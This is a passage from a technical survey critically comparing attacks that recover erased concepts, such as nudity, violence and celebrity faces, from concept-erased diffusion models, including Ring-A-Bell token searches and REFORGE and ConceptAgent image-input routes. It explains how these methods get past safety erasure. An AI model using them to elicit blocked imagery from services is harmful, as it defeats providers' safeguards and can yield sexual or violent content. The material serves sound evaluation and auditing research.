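In *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?*, Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2023) first derived a white-box attack that compares the noise predictions of the original and erased models over all the denoising steps, whereas P4D compares them at one step. They then removed both denoisers, since a tester often can't access the erased model's denoiser. The resulting method, Ring-A-Bell, needs only a text encoder.

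Ring-A-Bell begins with pairs of sentences that differ only in the concept. For violence, one sentence might describe a person who is bleeding and the other the same person unharmed. The average difference between their embeddings gives a direction for the concept, $\hat{c}$, just as it does in BEAP. Ring-A-Bell adds this direction, with a strength $\eta$, to $f(P)$, the text encoder's embedding of an ordinary prompt $P$. It then looks for $K$ tokens whose embedding comes as close as possible to the sum:

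$$\min_{\hat{P}}\;\big\lVert f(\hat{P}) - \big(f(P)+\eta\,\hat{c}\big)\big\rVert_2^2$$

Because tokens are discrete, Hsu and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which needs no gradients. It starts with 200 random prompts. In each generation, it compares the prompts' embeddings with the target, combines parts of the better prompts and replaces some tokens at random. Over 3,000 generations, it evaluates about 600,000 candidate prompts on the tester's own computer, without sending any queries. Dang and colleagues measured an average running time of about 24 hours, but the tester can reuse the finished prompts on any number of models.

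The loss has no term for readability, so nothing steers the search towards sentences. That explains why the gibberish detector in the BEAP experiments flagged every Ring-A-Bell prompt.

#### The original results

Hsu and colleagues tested 95 I2P prompts for nudity and 250 for violence. They used CLIP ViT-L/14, so the encoders matched. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) without a safety filter. The "union" column counts a success if any of three versions of the search succeeded.

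| Concept and model | Original prompt | Ring-A-Bell | Union of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, unerased model | 52.63% | 93.68% | 97.89% |
| Nudity, ESD | 12.63% | 35.79% | 55.79% |
| Violence, unerased model | 60.4% | 96.4% | 99.6% |
| Violence, ESD | 42.4% | 54.0% | 86.0% |

Part of the increase on ESD comes from prompts that evoke the concept more strongly, since the rate also rose on the unerased model. With the original prompts, ESD produced nudity 24% as often as the unerased model. If that ratio had stayed the same, Ring-A-Bell would have scored about 22% on ESD. The other 13 points or so are better evidence that the new wording bypassed the erasure.

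Matching the target embedding doesn't guarantee success. Hsu and colleagues also ran the search with PEZ, which uses the encoder's gradients. On the unerased model, both searches scored 93.68% for nudity. On ESD, the genetic search scored 35.79% and PEZ only 11.58%, but against a negative prompt, PEZ scored 56.84% and the genetic search 34.74%. Both searches used the same target embeddings, so the difference must come from the remaining error in each match. Ring-A-Bell can't correct for this error because its loss contains no information about the erased denoiser.

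Longer prompts didn't help with nudity either. On ESD, the rate fell from 35.79% with 16 tokens to 20% with 77, perhaps because the same number of generations wasn't enough to search the larger space. For violence, 77 tokens worked best.

Hsu and colleagues also tried Ring-A-Bell prompts on Midjourney, DALL·E 2, Gen-2 and a hosted version of Stable Diffusion XL. They reported how many tokens they had to adapt in each prompt before the service produced the concept, but gave no success rate. For nudity, the average was between 33.5 and 44.5 tokens on the first three services and 1.33 on Stable Diffusion XL. The searched prompts had only 16 tokens, so on the first three services the adaptations outnumbered the tokens from the search. The experiment shows that the services could produce such pictures, but it is weak evidence about whether the prompts transferred.

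#### Later tests

Other researchers have since used Ring-A-Bell as a standard baseline, and their results vary widely. Against Concept Ablation, which redirects a concept towards a broader one, Hsu and colleagues measured a success rate of 89.47% for nudity, while Dang and colleagues measured 12%. The two erased models can't have been equally good, because unmodified prompts produced nudity 58.95% of the time on the model Hsu and colleagues tested and 6% on the one Dang and colleagues tested.

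*TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared many erasure methods on the same ready-made prompts and also used prompts from P4D. The paper's own method, also called TEA, retrains the text encoder until a second network can no longer distinguish prompts with the concept from similar prompts without it. The table gives the ASR for nudity on versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Erasure method | Part that changes | Ring-A-Bell prompts | P4D prompts |
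|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 98.13% | 86.40% |
| SPM | Modules added to the denoiser | 91.59% | 71.32% |
| ESD | Denoiser | 26.17% | 26.10% |
| UCE | Cross-attention layers | 21.50% | 33.09% |
| SalUn | Denoiser | 3.74% | 5.15% |
| GLoCE | Modules added to the denoiser | 0.00% | 5.51% |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 0.93% | 1.10% |
| DES | Text encoder | 0.93% | 1.10% |
| TEA | Text encoder | 0.00% | 2.21% |

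The Ring-A-Bell percentages imply 107 prompts, so AdvUnlearn failed on only one. Its adversarial training may explain this, but so may its altered text encoder, which gives the tokens found by the search different embeddings than the public CLIP does. DES and TEA also alter the encoder and score just as low. But a changed encoder can't be the whole explanation, because SalUn and GLoCE also score low with the original one. SalUn's low score came with worse image quality, as its FID was 36.44 and no other method in the comparison exceeded 14.37.

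A low score from transferred prompts is weak evidence that the concept is gone. Learned embeddings and inversion both recovered nudity from AdvUnlearn. Similarly, no Ring-A-Bell prompt worked on GLoCE, but in tests with celebrities, Farashah and colleagues measured a 38% success rate with UnlearnDiffAtk, which optimises its prompts on the erased model.

### Recovering a celebrity's face

Ring-A-Bell concentrates on nudity and violence, broad concepts that many different words can evoke. A particular person's face is a much narrower concept. *Probing Unlearned Diffusion Models* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2024) develops a transferable attack for such narrow concepts. It assumes that the tester doesn't know the erasure method and can't optimise anything on the erased model, so it uses the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 as the substitute.

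The method builds on textual inversion. As in CCE, the tester adds a placeholder word to a neutral prompt, "a photo of", and learns its embedding $v$ from pictures of the person. An embedding learned on the original model usually fails on models with the person erased. Han and colleagues suggest this is because it ends up close to the embedding of the person's name, which is where most erasure methods act.

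To push the search further away, they alternate between finding an embedding and erasing it from the substitute. The search step is ordinary textual inversion. The erasure step fixes $v$ and changes the substitute's weights $\theta$, so that the placeholder has the same effect as the neutral prompt alone:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c(v))-\mathrm{sg}[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_0)]\rVert_2^2$$

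Here $c(v)$ is the embedding of the prompt with the placeholder, and $c_0$ is the embedding without it. The operator $\mathrm{sg}$ treats the second prediction as a fixed target, so that training does not alter the model's response to the neutral prompt. After each erasure, the next search has to find another embedding that still produces the face. Some of these later embeddings may lie in regions that real erasure methods miss.

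#### Results across four erasure methods

*Probing Unlearned Diffusion Models* tests UCE, ESD, Forget-Me-Not and Concept Ablation, all applied to Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table gives the average success rate over the four. Han and colleagues optimised the UnlearnDiffAtk prompts on ESD and also sent them to the other three models.

| Concept | Prompt alone | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiffAtk | Han and colleagues |
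|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 23.3% | 54.0% | 55.0% | 94.5% |
| English springer (a dog breed) | 17.8% | 4.3% | 18.0% | 42.8% |
| Van Gogh's style | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 45.3% |
| Nudity | 17.2% | 36.2% | 23.4% | 64.9% |
| Barack Obama | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 55.5% |

Neither attack that produces text ever recovered Obama's face. But the UnlearnDiffAtk baseline looks weak. Han and colleagues optimised it on ESD, and even there it recovered nudity only 13.5% of the time, well below most other published results.

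CCE is a fairer comparison because it also learns an embedding. For Obama, CCE embeddings learned on one of the four erased models worked on that model 43% of the time, on average, and on the other three 19% of the time. The new method worked 55.5% of the time without using any erased model in the search. But a CCE embedding learned on ESD recovered Obama from UCE in 67% of cases, compared with 39% for the new method.

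Some low scores may come from a poor embedding rather than thorough erasure. On the unerased model, the learned embedding for Monet's style succeeded only 50% of the time, although Monet's name always worked. Its success rates on the erased models, between 9% and 29%, should therefore be compared with 50%, not 100%. The embedding for Brad Pitt succeeded 98% of the time on the unerased model and between 81.5% and 97% on the erased ones.

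#### The output is an embedding

The search returns a set of embeddings for the placeholder word rather than a text prompt, so, as with CCE, a tester can't send the result through an API. Han and colleagues call the setting black-box because the search doesn't use the erased model.

Replacing the embedding with the nearest real token is unlikely to solve the problem. Han and colleagues attribute the failure of text-based attacks on faces to the limited choice in a fixed vocabulary, and their 0% results for Obama are consistent with this.

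The tester also has to decide which embedding to use. The algorithm saves a new candidate in every round, and Han and colleagues say only that the candidates include a transferable one. To find it, the tester has to try candidates on the erased model and check the pictures, so even this method uses some feedback from its target.

### Newer generators with other encoders

There are few measurements of how well prompts transfer to generators unlike Stable Diffusion 1.4. The most useful ones cover Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1, two flow-matching models that use a transformer instead of a U-Net. Both encode the prompt with CLIP and with T5, a language model from Google. These measurements don't cover autoregressive generators, which build a picture from a sequence of tokens.

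On an unerased copy of Stable Diffusion 3.5, Farashah and colleagues measured an attack success rate (ASR) of 37.97% with Ring-A-Bell prompts and 47.11% with P4D prompts. The rates on the unerased Stable Diffusion 1.4 were 98.13% and 86.40%. Judging from the percentages, the newer model was tested on fewer prompts (79 and 121, compared with 107 and 272), so the comparison is only approximate. The drop could come from the different encoders, but the newer model may also have learned less about nudity. Either way, more than half of the prompts failed on the newer model without any erasure. If the same prompts failed on an erased version, most of those failures would not be evidence about the erasure.

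Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Erased, But Not Forgotten*, looked at why Ring-A-Bell might fail on FLUX. They computed its direction for nudity in both text encoders, CLIP and T5, and searched each vocabulary for the closest words. The five closest in CLIP were all words for being undressed, while those in T5 included "matter" and "leader". They concluded that a word-by-word search finds little of use in T5 because T5 represents whole sentences. The test is suggestive but narrow, since a direction could affect whole prompts without lying near any single word.

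They then ran several attacks on FLUX.1 [dev] and on seven versions of it with nudity erased, using 109 I2P prompts. The last column is an average of the seven published rates.

| Attack | What guides the search | Unerased FLUX | Average of seven erased versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 44.04% | 25.95% |
| Ring-A-Bell | Text encoder | 40.36% | 23.71% |
| Ring-A-Bell, union of three | Text encoder | 65.14% | 35.25% |
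| Reason2Attack | A language model's reasoning | 67.88% | 61.73% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | Weights of the tested model | 100.00% | 79.55% |

A single Ring-A-Bell search did slightly worse than the unmodified prompts. The union did better, but it had three chances per prompt, and three tries with the unmodified prompts might have helped too. For violence, however, Ring-A-Bell raised the average over the erased versions from 56.41% to 61.82%.

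Jiang and colleagues say that attacks designed for Stable Diffusion perform poorly on FLUX. Their results support this for Ring-A-Bell but not for UnlearnDiffAtk, which recovered nudity from every erased version in at least 64% of cases. UnlearnDiffAtk has the advantage of running on FLUX itself, but it takes more than 20 minutes per prompt. The erased versions could evidently still generate nudity when Ring-A-Bell failed to elicit it.

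Dang and colleagues also ran Ring-A-Bell on their open-source stand-ins for commercial services. For nudity, they report rates of 50% on the Stability AI model and 54% on the DALL·E 2 model. With 20 prompts per test, every rate must be a multiple of 5%, so the 54% figure must contain an error.

### Does knowing the encoder count as black-box access?

Dang and colleagues object to calling methods like Ring-A-Bell black-box. They argue that the CLIP encoder is part of the generator, so a tester who relies on it already has access to a component of the tested model. If the model uses another encoder, the method becomes a transfer attack. Others call a method black-box if it doesn't need access to the denoiser. *Dark Miner* (Meng, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes Ring-A-Bell as black-box and model-agnostic, in contrast to P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk.

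A tester can often obtain the right encoder without the provider's help, because developers reuse public ones. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) describes an edited CLIP encoder that also works in FLUX, where it cut nudity generation by nearly 50% with no further training. Farashah and colleagues likewise moved encoders they had retrained for Stable Diffusion 3.5 into FLUX, and the success rates of all three sets of attack prompts fell. Such swaps work only if the models expect the same kind of embedding.

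This reply is convincing for models with published designs but much weaker for a closed service, whose provider may have trained its own encoder or altered a public one, as AdvUnlearn does. Ring-A-Bell's search can run without the tested model, but its success depends heavily on which encoder that model uses, so "model-agnostic" is too strong a description.

A tester could check whether the service's text encoder resembles CLIP by running the same search on a concept the provider has no reason to erase, such as a bicycle. If nonsensical tokens chosen for their CLIP embedding make the service generate bicycles, the encoders are probably similar, and a failure to produce the supposedly erased concept is stronger evidence that it was erased. The check works only if the API passes prompts to the model unchanged.

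## Probing through the image input

A prompt found on a substitute model must pass through the tested model's text encoder and any changes the erasure made to how the model links words to images. An input image reaches the denoiser by a different route, so if the service accepts images, the tester can also use them to look for the erased concept.

Stable Diffusion's image-to-image mode has a strength setting, which controls how much noise the program adds to the user's picture before denoising it. At a strength of 0.7, the program adds noise up to 70% of the schedule and skips the first 30% of the denoising. The denoiser receives the picture as a noisy latent and receives the prompt only through cross-attention. UCE and ESD-x change only cross-attention, and AdvUnlearn changes only the text encoder. None of the three changes the rest of the denoiser, which turns rough shapes into detailed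 ones.

Rough shapes survive a surprising amount of noise. At a strength of 0.7, Stable Diffusion 1.4's noise schedule gives the picture a weight of about 0.29 and the noise a weight of 0.96, so each number in the latent is mostly noise. But noise averages out over an area and a patch of colour doesn't. If $m$ neighbouring numbers share the value $s$, their average is

$$\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,s \;\pm\; \sqrt{\frac{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}{m}}$$

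Averaging over a patch of 8 × 8 latent numbers, which covers 64 × 64 pixels, reduces the noise to 0.12. Stable Diffusion scales its latents so that a typical number has a size of about 1, which makes the patch's colour more than twice as large as the noise. Fine texture disappears, but the layout and main colours remain. The denoiser then no longer depends on the prompt for the layout, which a broken link between word and picture would damage most.

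### REFORGE

RECALL showed that an optimised image can recover erased concepts, but it needs gradients from the erased model. *REFORGE* (Zou, Li and colleagues, March 2026) presented a black-box successor that takes its gradients from a public substitute model. Renyang Liu, RECALL's first author, also co-wrote *REFORGE*.

REFORGE first simplifies a reference picture of the concept until it resembles a rough painting. It removes fine detail with a median filter, limits the picture to six colours and redraws it in broad strokes. The substitute model then processes this sketch together with a prompt that names the concept. The model's cross-attention maps show which regions respond most to the prompt, and REFORGE scales these maps into a mask $M$ with values between 0 and 1.

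The third stage adjusts the sketch $x$ so that its latent moves towards the latent of the reference $x_{\mathrm{ref}}$. With $\mathcal{E}$ as the substitute's image encoder and $n$ as the number of values in the latent, the loss and update are

$$L_{\mathrm{align}} = \frac{1}{n}\lVert \mathcal{E}(x_{\mathrm{ref}})-\mathcal{E}(x)\rVert_2^2, \qquad x \leftarrow x-\eta\,\big(M\odot\nabla_x L_{\mathrm{align}}\big)$$

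The tester then sends the finished picture and the prompt to the erased model.

This loss doesn't include a denoiser. It reaches zero when the sketch and the reference have the same latent, so each update restores some of the detail that the first stage removed. The mask speeds this up in the regions linked to the concept but doesn't change the target. How closely the submitted picture resembles the reference therefore depends on the step size $\eta$ and the number of updates. The paper doesn't report either value, or how much noise the erased model adds to the picture.

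One ablation suggests that this resemblance matters. Zou and colleagues found that mean squared error worked better than an L2 loss. The gradients of the two losses point in the same direction and differ only in length, so the better result probably comes from how far the sketch moved.

#### Results on six erased models

The tests used 150 prompts for nudity, 45 for parachutes and 48 for Van Gogh's style. For each prompt, another generator produced a reference picture, and the researchers dropped prompts whose reference didn't show the concept. The table compares REFORGE's attack success rate (ASR) with that of the prompt alone. DoCo is an erasure method that uses adversarial training.

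| Erasure method | Nudity, prompt alone | Nudity, REFORGE | Parachute, prompt alone | Parachute, REFORGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 32.00% | 65.33% | 15.55% | 93.33% |
| UCE | 54.66% | 69.33% | 6.66% | 71.11% |
| AdvUnlearn | 4.66% | 62.66% | 4.44% | 57.77% |
| DoCo | 76.00% | 89.33% | 46.66% | 91.11% |
| MACE | 24.00% | 14.66% | 6.66% | 11.11% |
| ConceptPrune | 94.66% | 98.00% | 95.55% | 97.77% |
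| Average | 47.66% | 66.55% | 29.25% | 70.36% |

For Van Gogh's style, the average rose only from 71.17% to 74.99%. Two of the six models already produced the style from every unmodified prompt, so their rates could not rise.

Text attacks rarely worked on AdvUnlearn. On nudity, Ring-A-Bell and MMA, which both optimise text, had success rates of 2.33% and 1.33%, but REFORGE, which attacks through the image input, reached 62.66%. AdvUnlearn retrains only the text encoder, which the image input bypasses.

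AdvUnlearn also accounts for REFORGE's lead on nudity. Ring-A-Bell averaged 58.55% over all six models, but without AdvUnlearn its average is about 70%, compared with 67% for REFORGE. The claim that REFORGE "consistently outperforms" the baselines is therefore too strong for nudity, although its lead on parachutes is clear. REFORGE's images fit the prompts better, with an average CLIP score of 24.19 for nudity, against 16.52 for Ring-A-Bell.

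On MACE, REFORGE recovered nudity in 22 of 150 cases, while the prompt alone produced it in 36. Every other attack in the comparison also did worse than the prompt alone. These results don't show that MACE had removed the concept, because RECALL did much better in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Its success rate for parachutes was at least 88% on every model, including MACE. For nudity, its lowest rate on any model was 59.86% with the I2P prompts, and 53.12% and 32.03% with two other prompt sets. These prompt sets differ from the one used for REFORGE, but the gap is large enough to suggest that REFORGE missed a weakness that a search with access to the weights could find. MACE's edited cross-attention layers and adapters may still respond to the concept's name in the prompt, whatever the input image shows. Zou and colleagues don't discuss REFORGE's result on MACE.

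#### Is a limit of ten queries fair?

Zou and colleagues allowed each method ten requests to the erased model, to reflect the constraints on a real attacker. This limit affects the methods very differently.

SneakyPrompt uses reinforcement learning, so it has to learn which changes to the prompt help from the model's responses. With ten requests, it averaged 32.88% for nudity, 17.40% for parachutes and 35.76% for Van Gogh, all lower than the prompt alone. These scores are therefore weak evidence of how well SneakyPrompt would do with a normal number of requests, and they make it a poor baseline.

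Ring-A-Bell and MMA finish their searches before they contact the erased model, so the request limit doesn't affect them. REFORGE also optimises without querying the erased model, and its algorithm then sends one request per prompt. The paper doesn't explain what the other nine allowed requests are for. Repeating the same input wouldn't help, because the experiments used a fixed random seed.

The ten-query limit may also exclude some of REFORGE's queries. The best denoising step for the attention mask was late for nudity, early for parachutes and in between for Van Gogh, and a "preliminary analysis" identified the best layers. If that analysis measured success on the erased models, its queries aren't counted in the ten.

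A limit of ten queries would also rule out the query-based searches. DiffZOO probably needs nearly 2,000 for a full search, and BEAP would have to stop after its first round of candidates. This limit makes sense for a customer who risks losing an account, but an auditor working with the provider could send many more. A graph of success against the number of queries would serve both and show how each method performs with the number of queries it was designed for.

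A larger imbalance is that REFORGE uses a picture of the concept, while the baselines use only text. The comparison needs a baseline that combines the prompt with the unmodified reference picture. Liu and colleagues tested this baseline for RECALL. For parachutes, it succeeded 94% of the time on ESD and 60% on UCE, compared with 93.33% and 71.11% for REFORGE. The prompts and reference pictures weren't identical, but most of REFORGE's success with parachutes may come from the picture itself rather than the optimisation.

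### ConceptAgent

ConceptAgent, which Sun and colleagues presented in May 2026, also starts from a picture, but one that doesn't show the erased concept. A multimodal language model describes the concept's shape, colours, texture and usual surroundings, and suggests other objects with a similar shape. For a golf ball, that might be another small round object. ConceptAgent then has the erased model draw the other object, cuts out its silhouette with a segmentation program, and fills the silhouette with the concept's colours.

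The program then compresses this coloured silhouette and adds noise up to step 70 of 100. The erased model denoises it with a prompt that describes the concept's appearance. Next, the program pastes the result onto a background, adds noise up to step 35 and denoises it again to correct the lighting and shadows. Finally, the language model scores the candidates and picks the best.

Sun and colleagues tested golf balls, tench, garbage trucks and pistols, with 200 pictures per concept. They ran their main experiments on versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with concepts erased, and also recovered erased concepts on version 2.1. RECE extends UCE by repeatedly finding and erasing embeddings that still produce the concept, and SPEED restricts its edits to changes that should leave other concepts alone. The table shows the average share of pictures in which a ResNet-50 classifier recognised the concept,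 which was 90.0% for the unerased model.

| Erasure method | Before ConceptAgent | With GPT-5 | With Gemini 3.0 | With Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 5.3% | 83.6% | 83.6% | 76.0% |
| RECE | 0.0% | 74.8% | 76.4% | 77.5% |
| SPEED | 21.9% | 76.9% | 82.9% | 78.4% |

The published baseline for UCE changes to 0.5% in the Qwen results because the figure for pistols drops from 20% to 1%. That baseline does not use the language model, so one of the two figures must be wrong.

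Selecting among candidate pictures probably raises the other scores. With the published settings, one run takes 600 requests: 100 objects for the silhouettes, 100 recovered objects, 100 backgrounds and 300 finished candidates. The language model then ranks the 300 candidates by realism and by how well they show the concept. The baseline pictures were not selected this way. On UCE, pistols scored 98% with GPT-5 and 99% with Gemini, above the unerased model's 94%. Selection explains this more easily than recall does. The paper doesn't say whether the 200 test pictures came from one pool of candidates or from 200 separate runs, but neither procedure fits its description of the method as "one-shot".

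#### Does erasure mainly affect the early steps?

ConceptAgent is based on the claim that erasure mainly disrupts the early denoising steps, when the prompt determines what the picture will contain. Later steps depend more on the partly formed picture, so a tester who supplies such a picture can skip the stage where the erasure works.

Sun and colleagues support this claim with examples in which they switched models or prompts partway through generation. When the original model started the picture with the full prompt, the concept stayed even after they removed the prompt. When the erased model started the picture, the concept didn't return even after the original model took over. But both results would also occur if the erasure were equally strong at every step, because early steps determine the subject of a picture in diffusion models generally.

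The paper's first theorem doesn't settle the question either. It compares the size of the prompt's contribution with the size of the noise prediction for an empty prompt, which the paper takes to represent the picture's content. That prediction is largest at the start of denoising, when the latent is almost pure noise and contains hardly any content. The theorem also places the prompt's influence at low values of $t$, which are the last steps in the paper's notation.

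A better test would have the original model do the early steps and the erased model do the rest. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) ran this test on ten objects and three art styles, with the original model doing the first 5 or 10 of 50 steps. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept. The last column shows how often the classifier recognised unrelated concepts in ordinary use.

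| Erasure method | Concept's prompt alone | After 5 original steps | After 10 original steps | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

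Gradient ascent trains the model to do worse on pictures of the concept. Task Vector first trains it to do better on them and then applies the opposite change to the weights. The unerased model scored 78.0% on the same completions.

The claim holds up well for UCE, ESD-x and RECE. After five steps the picture has a weight of only about 0.12 in the latent, yet UCE's rate rises almost tenfold. But the claim fails for gradient ascent and Task Vector, whose later steps evidently suppress the concept too. Sun and colleagues tested ConceptAgent only on UCE, RECE and SPEED, which all make narrow edits to the weights, so their results don't show that ConceptAgent would work against broader methods like gradient ascent and Task Vector.

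#### What the API would have to offer

ConceptAgent needs to start denoising at step 70 and later at step 35. Stable Diffusion's image-to-image mode does this at strengths of 0.7 and 0.35, so the tester could upload the coloured silhouette and let the service compress it and add the noise, without controlling the model's internal state directly.

The method requires a service that runs a diffusion model, accepts pictures and lets the customer set the strength. A hosted version of Stable Diffusion could offer all three. OpenAI's image API accepts pictures but has no strength setting, and its models may not start from a noisy latent at all. If a service uses a fixed strength, it could be high enough to wipe out the silhouette or low enough to return it almost unchanged. Sun and colleagues ran their experiments on their own GPU and didn't test how sensitive the method is to this setting through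 an API.

REFORGE requires less access, since the tester only submits a picture and a prompt. But all its measurements come from copies of Stable Diffusion 1.4, so its claim to apply to closed services is also untested.

### Recall or copying?

If a tester submits a picture of a parachute and gets a picture of a parachute back, the model may have just copied the input. The result counts as recall only if the model adds something about the concept that the input didn't contain. Several controls could help separate copying from recall, and the table shows which ones the three papers report.

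| Control | RECALL | REFORGE | ConceptAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submit the picture without the prompt | Yes, with the unmodified reference | No | No |
| Repeat the test on a model that never learned the concept | No | No | No |
| Measure the diversity of the outputs | Yes | No | No, only example pictures |
| Start from pictures without the concept | Yes, for nudity | No | Yes, as part of the method |

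#### The picture on its own

When Liu and colleagues submitted the reference image without a prompt, the erased models produced a recognisable parachute 83.20% of the time. The rates for the other concepts were 15.20% for churches, 9.01% for nudity and 0% for Van Gogh's style. RECALL's 97% success rate on parachutes is therefore weak evidence that the models recalled the erased concept. Copying from the image explains much less of its results for the other three concepts.

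The concepts probably differ in how much of their appearance survives the noise. A parachute is a large, simple shape against a plain sky. Van Gogh's style lies mostly in the brushwork, fine detail that noise removes, so the model has to regenerate it.

Adding the prompt to the parachute picture lowered the average from 83.20% to 69.20%. The prompt names the erased concept, which seems to have triggered the erasure on most of the models. On ESD, however, the prompt alone produced a parachute 4% of the time and the picture alone 20%, but the two together succeeded 94% of the time. Copying can't easily explain the jump from 20% to 94%, because both tests used the same picture. The prompt must have contributed, either through what remained of the word "parachute" or through related words such as "sky" and "skydiver".

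This control is incomplete because it used the original reference instead of the picture that RECALL had optimised. Submitting the optimised picture with an empty prompt would show how much of the concept the optimisation had put into it. The same test matters even more for REFORGE, because its loss moves the sketch back towards the reference. A tester could also run the detector on the picture before submitting it, since finding the concept in the output proves little if the detector already finds it in the input.

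#### A model that never learned the concept

The clearest test would use a model trained without any parachutes, since its output could come only from the input or from general knowledge of shapes and materials. Pham and colleagues ran a comparable check for learned embeddings, using concepts the model didn't know. TINA+ showed that such a check also matters for starting noise, because even a random network reproduced a recognisable face.

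The completions by Lu and colleagues are a partial substitute. Each erased model received unfinished pictures from the same original model, and success rates after ten steps ranged from 3.2% to 62.1% across the models. If the unfinished picture were enough, the rates would have been much closer together. The model erased with UCE must have kept some ability to finish the concept that the model erased with gradient ascent had lost.

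But gradient ascent pushes the model away from the concept rather than only removing what it learned, and it also reduced recognition of unrelated concepts to 52.2%. A model never trained on parachutes might complete a parachute more than 3.2% of the time.

Lu and colleagues also tested inpainting, in which the model fills in a hidden part of a picture. This comes closer to the partial editing that OpenAI's service offers. The classifier recognised the concept in 61.7% of the pictures completed by the gradient-ascent model, even though that model almost never drew the concept in the other tests. This happened because the classifier saw the whole picture, including the part given to the model. Measuring CLIP similarity to the concept in the filled-in area alone avoids this problem. The scores were 29.5 for the unerased model, 26.9 for UCE, 24.8 for gradient ascent and 22.7 for STEREO.

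#### Diversity and pictures without the concept

If a model only copies its input, its outputs should look alike. Liu and colleagues compared successful pictures using DINO features and found more variety with RECALL than with the reference alone or the reference and prompt together. They conclude that RECALL "recovers the original concept distribution".

The measurement doesn't fully support that conclusion. RECALL used a different prompt for each picture, while the test with the reference alone used no prompts, so some extra variety was bound to appear. The score also covers the whole picture, so the same copied church in front of fifty different landscapes would count as diverse. A more informative test would cut out the church in each output and measure how much it differs from the one in the reference.

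Among the mismatched references for nudity, pictures of people in swimwear had higher success rates than the clothed person or the bird. The picture of a man in swimwear is weak evidence of recall, because the detector counts a bare male chest as nudity and the picture may already have met that criterion. The picture of a woman in a bikini is the better control. Its success rate was lower than the man's but still higher than those of the unrelated pictures, which suggests that the model added some of what the detector found.

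The simplest version of the objection doesn't apply to ConceptAgent, which never receives a picture of the concept. But the language model supplies a detailed description, so a generator that can draw round objects, white surfaces and small dimples might combine them into a golf ball without having retained the concept. This is less likely for a tench, which a classifier has to tell apart from other fish, and ConceptAgent still scored between 65% and 79% on it. Running the same procedure for an object that the generator had never learned would show how well a description and a silhouette work on their own.

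A tester with only an API can run a version of that control for any image-based test by drawing an object that can't have been in the training data and giving it a made-up name. The tester submits the drawing with the same amount of blurring and the same settings as the picture of the erased concept. If the invented object comes back intact, the service is preserving its input, so a returned parachute is little evidence that the model retains the concept. If the invented object comes back as something else while the parachute returns with its lines and panels restored, the model probably still retains the concept.

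## What an API test shows about the model behind it

If a test through an API returns one picture that clearly shows the erased concept, it proves that the service can produce that concept. The result applies to the whole service, including the prompt rewriter, the generator and the filters, so it doesn't prove that the concept came from the generator's weights. The generator may have copied an uploaded picture or used something the service looked up. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, for example, describes a thinking mode that brings live web search into image generation. A generator that had lost all knowledge of a particular building might still draw it from the search results.

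A person can judge one picture, but a test may produce thousands, so testers usually rely on a detector.

### How often detectors are wrong

A detector can miss the concept or report it where it is absent. Its sensitivity is the share it flags among pictures that show the concept, and its false-positive rate is the share it flags among pictures that don't. Its precision is the share of flagged pictures that show the concept. Machine-learning researchers call sensitivity "recall", a word that has a different meaning in work on erasure.

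Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models*, measured these errors for several common detectors. The table gives their results on pictures from Stable Diffusion. The last column is derived from the published accuracy, which is consistent with a test set in which half the pictures contain the concept.

| Detector and concept | Sensitivity | Precision | Implied false-positive rate |
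|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet, nudity | 56.86% | 99.58% | 0.24% |
| Q16, nudity | 5.78% | 88.38% | 0.76% |
| ResNet-50, parachute | 70.20% | 99.86% | 0.10% |
| ResNet-50, church | 75.80% | 100% | 0% |

NudeNet missed 43% of the nude pictures, so many published success rates for nudity are probably too low. Q16, which is meant to detect harmful pictures in general, missed nearly all of the nude ones. Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) say in *UnsafeBench* that Q16 doesn't cover sexual content, which would explain the result.

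Detectors' error rates also depend on the style of the pictures. Qu and colleagues labelled about 10,000 real and AI-generated pictures by hand and compared detectors by F1 score, which combines sensitivity and precision into a number between 0 and 1. For sexual content, NudeNet scored 0.650 on real pictures and 0.596 on generated ones, while Stable Diffusion's safety filter scored 0.833 and 0.727. The detectors often missed nudity in an artistic style or in a grid of small pictures.

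For NudeNet, Liu and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with an F1 score of 0.73 on generated pictures and about 0.67 on real ones. Qu and colleagues took their generated pictures from Lexica, a public gallery, while Liu and colleagues generated theirs from prompts with and without the concept. An error rate measured on one collection may therefore not apply to pictures from a commercial service, so a careful tester would label a sample of those pictures by hand.

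Even human annotators disagree about which images are unsafe. Those in *UnsafeBench* reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Detector settings also vary. *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (2024) follows earlier papers in using one version of NudeNet with four categories of exposed body parts for Ring-A-Bell prompts, and a later version with six categories for P4D prompts. It sets the detection threshold at 0.45 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 0.6 for FLUX. Comparisons within one of its tables are fair, but the same picture could count as nudity in one table and not in another.

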